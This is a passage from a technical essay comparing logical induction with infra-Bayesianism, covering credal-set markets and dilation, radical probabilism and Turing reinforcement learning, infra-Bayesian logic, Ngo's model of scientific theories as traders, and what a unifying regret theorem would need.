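Nobody has defined a complete market of this kind. Kosoy's earlier *A measure theoretic generalization of logical induction* extends the market to general outcomes, but its traders pay the expected value of their portfolios under a single probability measure. As in her 2017 forecaster, the condition on this measure is that the traders can't gain.

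One could introduce a gap between buying and selling prices by replacing the measure with a credal set and charging the highest expected value in the set. But a credal set containing every distribution would then trivially satisfy the condition that no trader can exploit the market. The market would buy every ticket for nothing and sell it for its maximum payout, so its prices would convey no information. A definition would therefore also have to require the gap to narrow when a pattern exists.

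Another difficulty is that updating can widen the gap between buying and selling prices whatever the market learns. Suppose a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias are tossed independently, and the market learns only that they match. Before this news, the price of heads on the fair coin is 50 cents with no gap. If the market applies Bayes' rule to every distribution, the probability of heads becomes equal to the second coin's bias, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Buying then costs $1 and selling earns nothing, so no trader profits from the change. The same would have happened if the coins had differed. Statisticians call this dilation.

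Kosoy and Appel's update avoids dilation for someone who already holds the ticket on heads. It adds what the ticket would have earned if the coins had differed, and the total is 50 cents whatever the second coin's bias. The price then depends on what the agent would have received in a case that didn't occur, whereas an ordinary market offers everyone the same price. It's unclear how a market could set such prices for many traders with different plans.

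Demski's later post *Market Logic I* sketches a more general market in which goods can be anything priced between $0 and $1, not only logical sentences. He asks which logic would emerge from trades that are safe at any price. For example, a ticket that pays if it rains is always worth at least as much as one that pays only if it rains after a cloudy morning, so trading the second for the first is safe, and this trade corresponds to an implication. The market still has one price per good, which Demski notes in a footnote is a simplification, since real markets keep a small gap between buying and selling prices. He warns that he hasn't defined everything.

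The same post mentions an unpublished version of logical induction by Sam Eisenstat, based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false. Its prices for a sentence and its negation don't have to add up to $1. If a ticket on rain cost 30 cents and a ticket on no rain cost 55, the missing 15 cents would look like the gap between 30 and 45. The resemblance is suggestive, but the post doesn't connect it to credal sets or to worst-case decisions.

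### Changing beliefs without new evidence

A mathematician may become more confident in a conjecture without reading or observing anything new. Bayesian and infra-Bayesian updates both start from an observation, so neither directly describes this change. Radical probabilism is the position that such changes can be rational. Demski regards logical induction as a theory of these changes, because its criterion limits how prices may move but doesn't specify what must cause each movement.

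One limit is that an agent's current belief should equal the average of the beliefs it expects to have later. Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and expects to move to either 0.8 or 0.2 after an hour's thought. If the two are equally likely, the average is 0.5 and nobody can profit by predicting the change. If the agent thinks 0.8 is nine times as likely as 0.2, the average is 0.74, and a trader could buy at 50 cents and expect to make 24 cents.

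Kosoy replied that these changes can be treated as updates on "secret evidence". In the example, the agent can treat "I ended up at 0.8" as an observation that makes the claim 80% likely. She proposes making this evidence explicit with Turing reinforcement learning, her name for the design mentioned earlier in which the agent can run programs on a computer. The agent's beliefs about the physical world can then change because it has seen a program's output, and someone who tracked only its physical observations would see no cause for the change.

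Some guarantees for this setting follow from existing results. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for naming a digit of π correctly, and running a program to find the digit reduces that reward by 0.2. The partial hypothesis "the program prints the right digit" guarantees 0.8 per question. If each question is a separate round and this hypothesis is on a finite list, Appel and Kosoy's regret bound applies. But nobody has proved an infra-Bayesian counterpart to the theorem that a logical inductor's prices for a sequence of theorems approach $1 before the proofs are found. For that, the agent would need a hypothesis that relates the outputs it has seen to those it hasn't.

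Demski asked whether Turing reinforcement learning could represent every agent that changes its mind by thinking. Such an agent is a program, so a hypothesis could be that the program's recommendations should be trusted. Kosoy was fairly sure that this works in principle, but gave no proof. She accepted that hypotheses made only of opaque programs would need too much data and computation, and suggested combining programs with explicit structure.

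Demski still preferred a criterion that treats the agent's reasoning as a black box. He wanted to say which changes of belief are acceptable without first describing the evidence behind each one. He also argued that human preferences change through deliberation, and that a theory of agents should allow for this. Kosoy found it easy to imagine that people have fixed preferences, and thought that part of what looks like deliberation about values might be strategic pretense.

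The disagreement about beliefs seems to be mostly over which description is more useful. Any change in beliefs that satisfies the averaging condition can be described as an update on hidden evidence, so Turing reinforcement learning doesn't exclude it. But it's impossible to write down an accurate prior over the outputs of all programs, for the same reasons as before, so the agent would need partial hypotheses about computations as well as about the physical world. The choice of description matters more for proving theorems, because a market covers every efficient trader at once, while a list of hypotheses makes it possible to bound regret.

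### A logic for partial hypotheses

Infra-Bayesian logic is meant to combine hypotheses without listing every combination. In Kosoy's simplest version, each statement stands for a set of distributions. Joining two statements with "and" gives the intersection of their sets, while "or" gives every distribution in either set plus all their weighted averages, since the result must be convex. One statement implies another if the first set lies inside the second. This version has no "not" or "if".

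This logic breaks some rules of classical logic. Take a single coin toss and the statements "certainly heads", "certainly tails" and "fair". Weighted averages of the first two give every possible probability of heads, so a fair coin satisfies "certainly heads or certainly tails". Yet "fair and certainly heads" is impossible, and so is "fair and certainly tails". In classical logic, "fair, and either certainly heads or certainly tails" would then be impossible too, but here a fair coin satisfies it.

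These weaker rules might make reasoning faster. Kosoy conjectures that for sets defined by linear equations, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a collection of statements is consistent. The same question is NP-hard in classical logic. As evidence, she considers a simpler logic in which each statement is a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. A candidate algorithm assigns each statement a number between 0 and 1, which represents the subspace's dimension as a fraction of the whole space. The numbers must satisfy

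(number for "a and b") + (number for "a or b") = (number for a) + (number for b),

and a statement can't have a larger number than one it implies. Linear programming can quickly determine whether suitable numbers exist. If the statements are consistent, the actual dimensions provide them. Kosoy has only a partial argument for the converse, that suitable numbers guarantee consistency.

The more expressive versions are less settled. Kosoy defined a higher-order logic that can describe whole environments, but later noted that its "and" and "for all" are continuous only on finite sets. A different class of infradistributions has a continuous "and", while the sets defined by linear equations might allow fast algorithms. She didn't know whether one class could have both advantages.

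Kosoy and Pathak's learner is the best evidence so far that linear equations are promising. It doesn't settle the conjecture about logic, because it deals with choosing arms and assumes that outcomes lie in a ball. Their hardness result for a simplex doesn't refute the conjecture either, since checking consistency is a different problem from finding the best arm.

### Scientific theories as traders

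Richard Ngo has proposed modeling empirical science as a market like a logical inductor, but with traders that bet on observations instead of theorems. Scientific theories resemble traders in that each can make predictions about one subject and ignore the rest, and several can succeed at once. Partial hypotheses can also be limited to one subject, but an infra-Bayesian agent that acts on them still has to combine them explicitly.

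Ngo lists several ways the market would need to change. A trader earns money only on new predictions, so a new theory gets no credit for explaining a century of old data. Scientists give some credit for this, though less than for predictions made in advance, because the author may have fitted the theory to that data. Solomonoff induction handles this problem by penalizing complexity, but scientists have no reliable way to measure the complexity of a theory.

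A market also treats an amended theory as a new trader, whereas scientists who correct one mistaken part of a theory can keep most of their confidence in the rest. Ngo suggests letting traders give money to other traders or invest in them, so that new traders could build on existing ones without repeating their work. This might help with conjunctions, since a trader that needed 20 rules could rely on the 20 traders that had already learned them. Ngo hasn't worked out how such investments would operate, and he isn't sure which of the changes would be improvements.

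He also notes that a trader's wealth is a poor measure of how true its theory is. If a theory's money is split equally among ten nearly identical versions, each has a tenth as much but is just as accurate. A commenter added that the published algorithm can use any computable ordering of traders, so the traders' starting budgets don't indicate which theories deserve trust. The commenter thought Oesterheld and colleagues' auctions were a better model because hypotheses in them lose their influence when they run out of money.

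### What a unifying theorem would say

A theorem would join the two theories if it gave an agent the benefit of all its true partial hypotheses together. For every finite set of true hypotheses M₁, …, M_k on the agent's list, it would show that

average reward over T rounds ≥ V(M₁ and … and M_k) − r(T),

where V is the worst-case value and r(T) tends to zero as T grows. In the example with two bits, the agent would have to earn close to 1 a day from a list containing only A and B.

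This inequality isn't enough by itself, because for a finite list and separate rounds it already follows from adding all the conjunctions to the class, provided that the enlarged class has a small enough decision-estimation coefficient. The new theorem would have to avoid processing each conjunction separately. It would also have to cover hypotheses about computations and give the agent prices for unproved sentences that no efficient trader could exploit. Kosoy and Pathak avoid the separate processing for linear equations and balls. Logical inductors produce such prices, but without any guarantee about reward.

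There are limits on how general such a theorem could be. Kosoy says that efficient algorithms with good regret bounds are impossible for some large classes, such as all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time. She hopes to find a class small enough to be feasible but rich enough to be useful. The agent could instead be much slower than its hypotheses, as a logical inductor is much slower than its traders, but the theorem would then be a result about ideal reasoners. In either case, it would need an assumption that rules out irreversible mistakes.

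Kosoy told Demski that a theory would convince her if it kept all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and allowed a wider range of goals. Demski agreed that logical induction doesn't do this, but suspected that a broader theory contains both.
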